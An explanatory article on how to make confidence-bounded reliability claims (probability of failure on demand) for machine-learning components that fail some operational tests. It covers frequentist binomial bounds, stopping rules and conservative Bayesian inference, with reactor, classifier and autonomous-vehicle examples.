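# Reliability claims for machine-learning components that fail during operational testing

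## What a claim about failure on demand says and how testing supports it

Reliability engineers describe many safety-critical components by how often they fail when they have to act. For example, a protection system in a nuclear power station must shut the reactor down when sensor readings become dangerous, and an image classifier in a vehicle must name the object in each picture the camera takes. Each such occasion is a demand, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use. A reliability claim gives an upper bound on the pfd, such as one in a thousand, and a level of confidence that the true value lies below it. The most direct evidence for the claim comes from operational testing, in which engineers run the component on demands drawn at random from its pattern of use and count the failures.

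The standard calculation covers tests with no failures. Engineers developed it for conventional software, in which programmers write the behaviour as explicit instructions. Machine-learning components learn their behaviour from training data and usually fail some tests. How much reliability a safety engineer can still claim after such failures is an open problem.

### Demands, profiles and oracles

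Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the example of a reactor protection system. A demand on this system was a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, in which it had to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards. The utility company owned a simulator that could produce such readings.

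To make the simulated demands representative, the engineers needed an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of demands in real use. They first listed scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each one a probability. Then, for each scenario, they set a distribution over details such as the size and location of the break. They generated each test demand by randomly drawing a scenario and then its details from these distributions.

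Testing also needs an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a response was a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines profile and oracle in one formula. Write P(x) for the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and O(x) for the oracle's verdict on the component's response to x, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

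pfd = Σ P(x) · O(x), summed over all possible demands x.

A program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the sum of the profile probabilities of the demands on which it fails. Suppose a shutdown program fails on exactly three demands, with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.00005 and 0.000001 (invented figures). Its pfd is 0.000251, and about 80% of that comes from the first demand. In a second plant where that demand never arises, the same program would have a pfd about one-fifth as large. A pfd therefore applies to a component in a particular use, and a claim about it has to specify that use.

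### Why deterministic software has a failure probability

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a probability of failure is meaningful for a program, even though the program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The program's environment feeds it a random sequence of inputs, so an incorrect program produces errors at random times. Some software experts once concluded that such probabilities were meaningless, because software does not wear out and a program without random elements gives the same response whenever the same input and internal state recur (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*).

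A claim about failure on demand involves two kinds of uncertainty. The pfd measures aleatory uncertainty, which arises because nobody knows which demand will come next. The level of confidence expresses epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the assessor does not know which demands fail and so does not know the pfd itself. More testing reduces the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd but leaves the next demand as random as before.

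The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s depended on this distinction. Its software-based protection system was originally required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that 10⁻³ was sufficient, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler secondary system, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Nobody had stated in numbers how confident the assessors were in either bound, or how confident they needed to be.

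### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Most software testing aims to find faults, so testers pick hard, unusual or suspicious cases that are likely to reveal them. Operational testing instead estimates the pfd, which requires the ordinary mix of demands, most of which the component will handle without trouble. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and operational testing to the driving examination.

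The number of faults found is a poor guide to reliability. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

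The same caution applies to the benchmark scores developers use to compare machine-learning models. Many benchmarks collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, so the share of tasks a model fails does not estimate its pfd in any particular use. Testers can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the results, provided they know how the test cases were chosen.

### The failure-free calculation

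Suppose a component has a pfd of p, and each test demand comes independently from the operational profile. The component passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor wants to claim that p lies below a bound b. If the true pfd were b or worse, the chance of n successes in a row would be at most (1 − b)ⁿ. The assessor chooses n large enough to make that chance small. For a level of confidence C, the requirement is

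(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − b).

For a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, ln 0.01 is −4.60517 and ln 0.999 is −0.0010005. Their ratio is 4,602.87, so the component must pass 4,603 tests without failure. When the bound b is small, ln(1 − b) is very close to −b, so the number of failure-free tests needed is about 4.6/b for 99% confidence and 3/b for 95%, the shortcuts given in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015). Making the bound ten times smaller therefore requires about ten times as many tests.

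Many papers give the figure as 4,602. That number comes from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution for the pfd that expresses what the assessor believes before the tests) and updates it to a posterior in the light of the results. With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1, the posterior density after n failure-free tests is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Integrating this density raises the power by one, and the posterior probability that the pfd lies below b comes out as

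1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹.

Now n + 1 must be at least 4,602.87, so 4,602 tests are enough. The uniform prior in effect counts as one extra success. Littlewood and Wright prove that the two methods differ by exactly one test, whatever the number of failures.

The numbers are nearly the same, but they mean different things. The frequentist calculation uses no prior and describes the test procedure. If the pfd were above 10⁻³, a run of 4,603 successes would occur at most 1% of the time. The Bayesian result is a probability about the pfd itself and depends on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that people make decisions based on either kind of "confidence", although the two are radically different.

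An engineer cannot treat the pfd as if it were 10⁻³ under either version. The Bayesian reading leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is between 0.001 and 1, and the bound alone does not show how much harm a pfd in that range could do. Littlewood and Wright therefore prefer to calculate the probability that the component survives its next m demands. With a uniform prior and n failure-free tests, that probability is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). After 4,602 failure-free tests, it is 99% for the next 46 demands, 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000, so an operator who expects 1,000 demands a year would face an 18% chance of at least one failure in the first year.

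### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. Each level corresponds to a band of pfd values for functions that act on rare demands, or a band of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or on frequent demands.

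An informative annex of the standard lists how much failure-free history existing software needs for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's figures, which are ten times as large as Ladkin's because the annex uses the strict end of each band and Ladkin uses the loose end.

| Level | Band for the pfd | Failure-free demands at 99% confidence, loose end (Ladkin) | Failure-free demands at 99% confidence, strict end (annex) | Band for dangerous failures per hour |
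|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 46 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 460 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An assessor can show that a probability of failure on demand (pfd) falls within a band or below it by showing that it is below the band's upper limit. After 46,000 failure-free demands, the assessor can claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴, which is better than SIL 3 requires.

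The levels apply to complete safety functions, which always involve some hardware, and Ladkin points out that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical requirement of this kind for software. Bishop and colleagues add that the standard gives no guidance on how confident an assessor should be that a system belongs in its level. In aviation, by contrast, a development level under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, does not imply any failure rate.

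### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The amount of testing required at the top of the table is impractical, even if every assumption behind the calculation holds. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered a typical flight-control requirement of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

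Their argument has one exception. If a system receives few inputs in real life and each test is short, testers can run years of demands in a short time. For a system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the same mission requirement falls to 16 days. This helps with rarely used shutdown systems whose tests are short. Testing faster than real time gains little for a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs every second.

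Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failure, the assessor can give it an even chance of surviving another t hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Strong prior belief could make up for less testing, but in one of their examples, an assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed that figure from the start.

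A good record of past projects provides only limited evidence that a new product will meet its reliability target. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, so the new product has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence lets an assessor justify claims of higher reliability, but not of extremely high reliability.

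The extreme requirements are reasonable because, even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Road vehicles present the same testing problem. Zhao and colleagues mention 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile as a possible target for driverless cars. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a fatality.

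### The assumptions behind the calculation

The failure-free formula assumes that the tests are independent, the test profile matches real use, the oracle is accurate, the component does not change and no failures occur. Machine learning makes all five conditions harder to meet. Verification still has to rely on tests, because mathematical proofs of correct behaviour do not scale to large neural networks, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains.

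Independence means that each test fails with the same probability whatever happened on the others. Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unwarranted in most cases, because most programs keep some internal state from one run to the next. They imagine a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run. It succeeds 65,535 times, which looks like excellent evidence of reliability, and then is certain to fail. Ladkin has a partial answer. If the software returns to a known initial state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do, earlier runs cannot affect later ones. If it does not, the assessor can treat everything from one restart to the next as a single demand. This keeps the mathematics valid, but for an operating system such a sequence of inputs will hardly ever occur twice, so nobody could show that the tests match future use. A classifier that keeps no state may still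 violate independence through its test data, because many images come from the same camera or drive and near-duplicates tend to succeed or fail together.

A matching profile means that each demand is as likely in the tests as in operation. Omitting even one demand can matter. Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination is missing from the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, a long failure-free history gives no warning. With machine learning, the mismatch is often broader. For example, a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital can have a higher error rate at hospitals with a different mix of patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there.

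The reactor engineers agreed that they could tell in every case whether the system had responded correctly. For an image classifier, the oracle is usually a label assigned by a person, and some of these labels are wrong. A wrong label can hide a real failure or make a correct response count as a failure.

Test results also apply only to the version that was tested. A vehicle on public roads will meet objects absent from its training data, so its developers have to collect new examples and retrain it. Zhao and colleagues note that manufacturers typically update their driverless cars during road testing, so an assessor has test miles from several versions and perhaps few from the latest.

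The remaining condition, a test without failures, suited the reactor because its regulator would not license software with a known fault. A failure ended the test, and the engineers had to find and remove the cause before testing again. Engineers can rarely trace a learned classifier's errors to one faulty line of code and correct it. The National Academies conclude that such components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete view of the scene and partly because learning from data is inherently statistical.

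In an invented example, developers test a classifier on 10,000 images, 9,000 taken by day and 1,000 by night. It gets 12 wrong, 4 of the daytime images and 8 of the night images. The failure-free formula does not apply, because it requires a test with no failures. An assessor who dropped the 12 failures and treated the other 9,988 images as a failure-free test would calculate a 99% upper bound of about 0.00046. The classifier failed on 0.0012 of its images, more than twice that bound.

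## Confidence bounds from counted failures when tests are independent

A component that fails some of its tests can still support a reliability claim, but the claim needs a weaker bound or a longer test. Suppose the tests meet every other condition of the standard calculation, so that each demand comes independently from the operational profile. A component with a pfd of p then fails r of its n tests with probability

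P(R = r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] · pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

This is the binomial distribution. The factor in square brackets is the number of ways r failures can occur among n tests. When r = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of no failures.

The demands can vary in difficulty. The hypothetical classifier failed 18 times as often on night images as on daytime ones. But if its developers drew all 10,000 images at random from real use, each draw had the same chance of producing a night image and the same overall chance of a failure. An assessor can then count the 12 failures together.

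### The exact upper bound

The simplest estimate of the pfd is r/n, which is 1.2 × 10⁻³ for the invented classifier. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, warn that an estimate from a single test campaign can be far from the true value. If a program has an even chance of completing a campaign without failing, half of such campaigns will give an estimated pfd of zero.

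An upper bound allows for this kind of luck. The assessor looks for the pfd at which so few failures would be improbable. For a level of confidence C, the bound b is the solution of

Σ [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] · bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − C, summed over j from 0 to r.

The left-hand side is the probability of r or fewer failures when the pfd equals b. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. Most statistical software can compute it as the C-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r.

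For the invented classifier, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the pfd is 1.94 × 10⁻³. At that pfd, 10,000 images would produce 19.4 failures on average, and 12 or fewer only 5% of the time. The one-sided 99% bound is 2.28 × 10⁻³. A program that prints a two-sided 95% interval will show an upper end of 2.10 × 10⁻³, because it leaves only 2.5% above the interval.

The bound is exact in the sense that its confidence level is at least C for any number of tests and any true pfd. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies learned by trial and error, uses it because common approximations can be badly overconfident when the failure probability is near zero. The usual normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to r/n, which for the classifier gives 1.77 × 10⁻³, about 9% too low. After a test with no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero, however short the test. *AgentAssay*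 (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, proves its guarantee with the exact interval but in practice uses the Wilson interval, a better approximation than the normal one, which would put the classifier's bound at 1.92 × 10⁻³.

In a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, the posterior density after r failures in n tests is proportional to pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, so the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. Its mean is (r + 1)/(n + 2), or 1.30 × 10⁻³ for the classifier, and its 95% bound matches the frequentist bound to three significant figures. The posterior also gives the probability of any other claim about the pfd. For example, the probability that the classifier's pfd is below 10⁻³ is only about 21%.

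### What each failure costs

An assessor can also fix the claim and calculate how many demands are needed to support it for each number of failures. The table gives these totals for two requirements that Littlewood and Wright compared. The totals for the pfd bound are their Bayesian figures plus one, which gives the frequentist figures.

| Failures | Total demands for a pfd below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence (frequentist) | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 (uniform prior) |
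|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,636 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,403 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,042 | 18,481 |
| 9 | 18,779 | 46,239 |

Under the pfd bound, the first failure adds 2,033 demands to the required test, the third adds 1,639 and the ninth adds 1,381. The number added falls towards 1,000 because a component exactly at the bound fails once in 1,000 demands on average. The demands beyond that are a margin against a worse component passing by chance, and the total margin grows more slowly than the number of failures.

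With 12 failures, the requirement is 22,816 demands. The invented classifier would therefore need to process another 12,816 images without an error, but at its observed failure rate it would get about 15 of them wrong.

A good component can be more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures than a shorter one that allows none. Suppose a component's true pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴, five times better than the required 10⁻³. It has a 40% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands that allows no failures, but an 86% chance of passing a test of 10,042 demands that allows up to three. Both tests give the same protection against a bad component. If the true pfd is only half the required bound, the test has to be much longer. A sample-size formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives about 42,000 demands for a 90% chance of passing and a 1% chance of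 accepting a component whose pfd is 10⁻³.

### Requirements on future operation

The right-hand column of the table rises much faster, although both requirements start from almost the same failure-free test. With a uniform prior, the probability of no failure in the next m demands, after r failures in n, is a product of r + 1 fractions:

(n + 1)/(n + 1 + m) × n/(n + m) × … × (n + 1 − r)/(n + 1 + m − r).

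After a failure-free test there is only one fraction, and for m = 46 it reaches 0.99 after 4,602 demands. After one failure there are two fractions, and each must be about 0.995, which takes roughly twice as many demands. Every further failure adds about 4,626 demands to the number required.

The chance of surviving the next 46 demands depends mainly on the average pfd in the posterior, so the requirement on future operation keeps that average near 1 in 4,600 however many failures occur. The pfd bound restricts only the probability that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³. When that bound is just met, the average pfd is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after a failure-free test but 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ after nine failures. The requirement on future operation is therefore stricter after failures, which Littlewood and Wright see as another reason to prefer it. The totals also depend on the prior. In Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative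 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worst-case priors make them about five to ten times as large.

For the invented classifier, the same formula gives a 94% chance of no error in the next 46 images and a 29% chance of none in the next 1,000. For less critical applications that can tolerate occasional errors, Salako and Muhammad suggest allowing up to a set number of future failures. With a uniform prior, the classifier has about a 95% chance of making no more than three errors in its next 1,000 images.

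### Repairing a fault and restarting the count

One proposal for the reactor software was to treat the program as new after each repair and repeat the original test. This looked conservative because the program received no credit for its successes before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright objected that a restart also discards the failure, which may be evidence of poor development or an unusually difficult problem. They proposed keeping the whole record and assuming that the repair had left the pfd unchanged. This gives the engineers no credit for removing the fault, but the fault's contribution to the pfd is unknown and may have been very small.

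Under their Bayesian version of the pfd bound, a program that fails once needs 6,635 demands in total. If it fails on demand 1,000, the repaired program must pass another 5,635 tests, 1,033 more than the 4,602 required if testing restarts. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, the repaired program must pass only 2,033 more. Restarting therefore requires fewer additional tests if the failure occurs before demand 2,033, and more if it occurs later.

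The requirement on future operation removes this exception. One failure raises the total to 9,229 tests, so even a failure on demand 4,602 leaves 4,627 to pass. Littlewood and Wright prove that keeping the record is always stricter than restarting when the requirement covers more than one future demand.

They acknowledge that their own rule does not cover the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault worse than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini's guidelines, an assessor of safety-critical software may sometimes have to restart the evaluation for this reason. A test long enough to satisfy both calculations would at least prevent a restart from hiding an early failure, although how much evidence remains valid after a repair is a separate problem.

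Unlimited restarts are the worst option because any program that sometimes works will eventually pass. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row. If the engineers restart the tests without repairing anything, its chance of passing at least once is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

### When to stop testing

A frequentist confidence level describes how often a test procedure gives a correct bound, and the procedure includes the rule for stopping. Suppose the invented classifier's twelfth error came on the last of its 10,000 images. If the developers had decided in advance to test 10,000 images, the 95% bound is 1.94 × 10⁻³. If they had decided to test until the twelfth error, the bound is calculated from the probability of needing at least 10,000 images, which equals the probability of at most 11 errors in the first 9,999. The same data then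 give a bound of 1.82 × 10⁻³.

The choice matters most when developers watch the results and stop at a favourable moment. The running bound falls slowly between failures and jumps at each new one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such abrupt changes in bounds on the probability of harmful output. Suppose the classifier's developers want to claim a pfd below 2 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. With 12 errors, they can make this claim from the 9,718th image onwards. They have a reason to stop at 10,000, because an error on image 10,001 would raise the bound to 2.07 × 10⁻³, and they would have to reach 10,331 images without another error before they could make the claim again.

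A component with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of meeting the pfd requirement at any one of the totals in the table. If its developers check after each total (4,603, 6,636, 8,403 and 10,042 demands) and stop the first time it passes, its chance of passing rises to 2.4%. More checks would raise it further.

The Bayesian posterior depends only on the numbers of failures and demands, so the reason for stopping does not change it. Littlewood and Wright can therefore use their totals as a stopping rule. This also helped the reactor engineers, who found it convenient to run the simulated demands in batches of similar scenarios. They could not stop at the first failure, because it might not have come first in a random order. They had to run every demand across all the scenarios, and could then apply the totals to the complete results. However, the posterior is only as reliable as its prior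 and the test record. An assessor who sees the successful attempt but not the failures before it will be misled by either method.

The simplest safeguard is to agree on the test in advance. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that customer and supplier settle on the confidence level, or on the number of runs required for each number of failures. Developers who want the option to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, no matter when testing stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one and finds that it increases the number of tests by only a small factor.

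### Expected failures

Any failure of the reactor protection system was unexpected and revealed a fault to remove. Developers of a learned classifier expect some errors and can rarely correct them one by one. Wiesbrock points out that one misclassified image therefore does not show that the classifier is defective, and that a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be satisfactory.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating these errors like random hardware failures. Functional-safety standards allow a system some rate of dangerous random failures, and the learned model would use up part of that allowance. Conventional software uses none of it, because the standards treat software faults as systematic and rely on careful development to control them. If every error of the invented classifier were dangerous, its 95% bound would use about a fifth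 of the 10⁻² pfd at the upper limit of SIL 2.

Developers can sometimes eliminate one kind of error by accepting more of another. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, consider software that estimates the ages of customers at shop tills. They set the age threshold after the test, just above the highest estimate for anyone under 18, so that the software misses no under-age customer in the test. Then they count the adults it flags unnecessarily. In a simulation with 1,500 under-age customers, the software flagged 23% of adults aged 18 to 50. In another with 600, it flagged 29%, because one outlier raised the threshold to almost 27.

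The failure-free formula still holds when developers choose a single threshold after the test, provided customers are independent, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues caution that this choice could make the result optimistic. The software will miss more than a fraction b of under-age customers only if all n test estimates fall below the level that a fraction b of such customers' estimates exceed, which has probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The formula no longer holds if developers adjust many settings to fit the same test data.

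Counting a classifier's failures and calculating a bound is routine statistics, but very low targets remain out of reach. The 95% lower bound on the invented classifier's pfd is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, so its developers would have to improve the classifier itself before they could claim 10⁻⁴. Even a far better classifier that made only 12 errors would need 19.4 million test images to support a pfd below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. The developers would also have to label those images correctly and draw them independently from real use. If the eight night errors in the present test came from near-identical pictures taken on one drive, they would provide much less evidence about the pfd than eight independent errors, but the binomial formula would give the same bound.

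## Conservative Bayesian bounds after observed failures

Operational tests are rarely the only evidence about a component, since its developers may also have simulation results, design reviews and the records of similar systems. A Bayesian assessor can include this evidence in the prior, but the uniform prior leaves it out. The uniform prior also implies 99.99% confidence, before any testing, that the pfd is worse than 10⁻⁴, and few developers would describe their product that way.

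A complete prior is hard to justify. The assessor would have to give a probability for every possible range of values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and Bishop and colleagues point out that experts struggle to state even one or two such probabilities. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusions depend heavily on them when there are few or no failures.

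Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a component's pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴. The assessor places the 75% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and spreads the other 25% evenly between 10⁻⁵ and 1. After 1,000 failure-free demands, confidence in the claim reaches 99.97%, because nearly all of that 25% lies on pfds so high that a short test rules them out. If the assessor instead places the 25% just above 10⁻⁴, which is also consistent with the stated belief, confidence reaches only 76.6%.

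Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs and reports the least favourable result. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 to calculate the probability of failure on the next demand. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a component that always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0105, about 21 times the expert's bound. After 50 failure-free demands, this probability falls to 0.00057. The calculations below assume independent tests, although Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that CBI can do without this assumption.

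### The worst prior after a failure-free test

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to confidence bounds. The assessor's main belief before testing is that, with probability θ, the component has met an engineering goal ε, a pfd target stricter than the required bound b.

The belief leaves open where the probability θ lies between 0 and ε, and where the remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. To find the worst arrangement, start with the effect of the test. After n successes, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each pfd value p by (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The probability θ supports the claim, and it keeps the least weight if all of it sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ does the most damage above b, where it counts against the claim, and it keeps the most weight if it sits as close to b as possible.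 The worst prior therefore has only two points, θ at ε and 1 − θ at b (strictly, just above b). The lowest posterior confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)].

In the invented example, θ is 0.75, ε is 10⁻⁵ and b is 10⁻⁴. For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 6.333, or 1.8458, and the denominator is 9.0005 × 10⁻⁵, so the component must pass 20,509 demands without failure. The standard frequentist calculation requires 29,956 demands, so the prior belief reduces the required testing by almost a third.

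If the assessor were only 50% confident that the component had met the goal, CBI would require about 32,700 demands, more than the other method. The two methods require the same number when this confidence, θ, is about 56%.

Under CBI, no amount of testing supports a bound below the engineering goal ε, because the stated belief allows all of the probability θ to lie between that bound and ε. For a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the goal, CBI requires about 184,600 demands and the frequentist calculation about 149,800.

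The saving depends on evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similarly verified systems that showed no safety faults in long operation, then adding evidence from simulation. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to neural networks, taking the partial prior knowledge from activities across the development lifecycle.

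### One failure and the smallest credible pfd

A failure changes where the probability lies in the worst prior. With r failures in n tests, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each pfd value p by pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. This factor is zero at p = 0, rises to a peak at the observed failure rate r/n and then falls. A component with an extremely low pfd would almost never fail in a test, so a failure removes most of the probability assigned to such a pfd.

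If the assessor allows the pfd to be zero, the worst prior can put all of θ there. One failure then eliminates θ, since a component with a pfd of zero cannot fail. Only the belief at b remains, so confidence in the claim is zero. More successes cannot restore it, because they multiply a weight that is already zero. The failure proves that the pfd is positive but does not establish a positive lower bound for it.

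Zhao and colleagues therefore add a smallest credible pfd, here written δ, and assume that the true pfd is certainly no lower. With one or more failures, the worst prior usually puts θ at δ and the rest at b. The required number of demands, including the failures, is then

n ≥ r + {r ln(b/δ) + ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)]} / ln[(1 − δ)/(1 − b)].

This version holds when the observed failure rate is no higher than b and the test record is less probable at δ than at ε. If the record is less probable at ε, θ goes at ε instead of δ. If the observed rate is above b, the remaining belief goes at that rate instead of at b.

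In the invented example with one failure and a smallest credible pfd of 10⁻⁶, b/δ is 100. The two logarithms in braces are 4.6052 and 1.8458, and the denominator is 9.9005 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 65,160 demands, more than three times the failure-free figure. The frequentist requirement rises from 29,956 to about 47,400, so the Bayesian requirement, which was the lower of the two before the failure, is now the higher.

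Making δ, the smallest credible pfd, ten times smaller adds about 23,000 demands per failure. With one failure, the total is about 87,600 demands for a δ of 10⁻⁷, 133,600 for 10⁻⁹ and 202,700 for 10⁻¹². The total grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

### Justifying a lower limit for a learned component

The formula gives more confidence in the claim if the assessor rules out very low pfds. The higher the smallest credible pfd, the more likely a good component is to fail in testing, and the less an observed failure counts against the claim. An assessor who sets this lower limit too high will be overconfident, so the limit needs evidence as much as the engineering goal does.

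For a whole vehicle, Zhao and colleagues base the limit on hardware failures. Tyres and engines occasionally fail catastrophically, so even perfect driving software could not reduce the probability of a fatality per mile to zero. They use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an illustration and suggest estimating the real figure from accident statistics. This argument does not apply to an image classifier assessed on its own.

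Conventional software may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a very simple program might be perfect than that a complex one is certainly imperfect but has an extremely small probability of failure on demand (pfd). It is much easier to argue that a learned classifier is certainly imperfect, because its developers have usually seen it make errors. Deriving a lower limit on its pfd from those errors requires estimating how often they will occur in use.

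The most direct evidence is a known failure. Since the pfd is the sum of the profile probabilities of all failing demands, it cannot be lower than the probability of any group of demands on which the component always fails. Suppose developers know that a classifier always fails when water covers the lens, and weather and maintenance records show that this affects at least one image in a million. The classifier's pfd is then at least 10⁻⁶. A similar argument could apply to images that contain too little information to identify the object, if the component cannot safely decline to answer.

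Errors on a separate sample from real use can also show that very low pfds are implausible, but only for the same version of the component. A statistical lower bound from that sample cannot justify complete certainty, because there is still some probability that the pfd is below it. The assessor should not use failures from the operational test to set the limit and then count them again in the formula.

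### Road testing of autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues compared CBI with a widely cited RAND Corporation study that used the frequentist calculation to estimate how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. Each mile counts as a demand and each fatality as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile in 2013. The engineering goal was a rate 100 times lower, and the smallest credible rate was 10⁻¹⁵.

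The frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicles have met the goal, and 476 million if only 10% confident.

One fatality reverses the advantage of the strong prior. For a stricter claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile, the failure-free formula requires 186 million miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 727 million for a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues report that after one fatality, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles and the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion.

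They also consider a company whose first fatality occurs after it has driven far enough to support a claim. Investigators find no design fault, and the company attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. If it had driven only the 69 million miles needed to match human drivers, the formula requires about 1.49 billion more without another fatality, over 20 times the original distance. Nearly all of the additional distance comes from the logarithm of b/δ, because the claimed rate, b, is about ten million times the smallest credible rate, δ.

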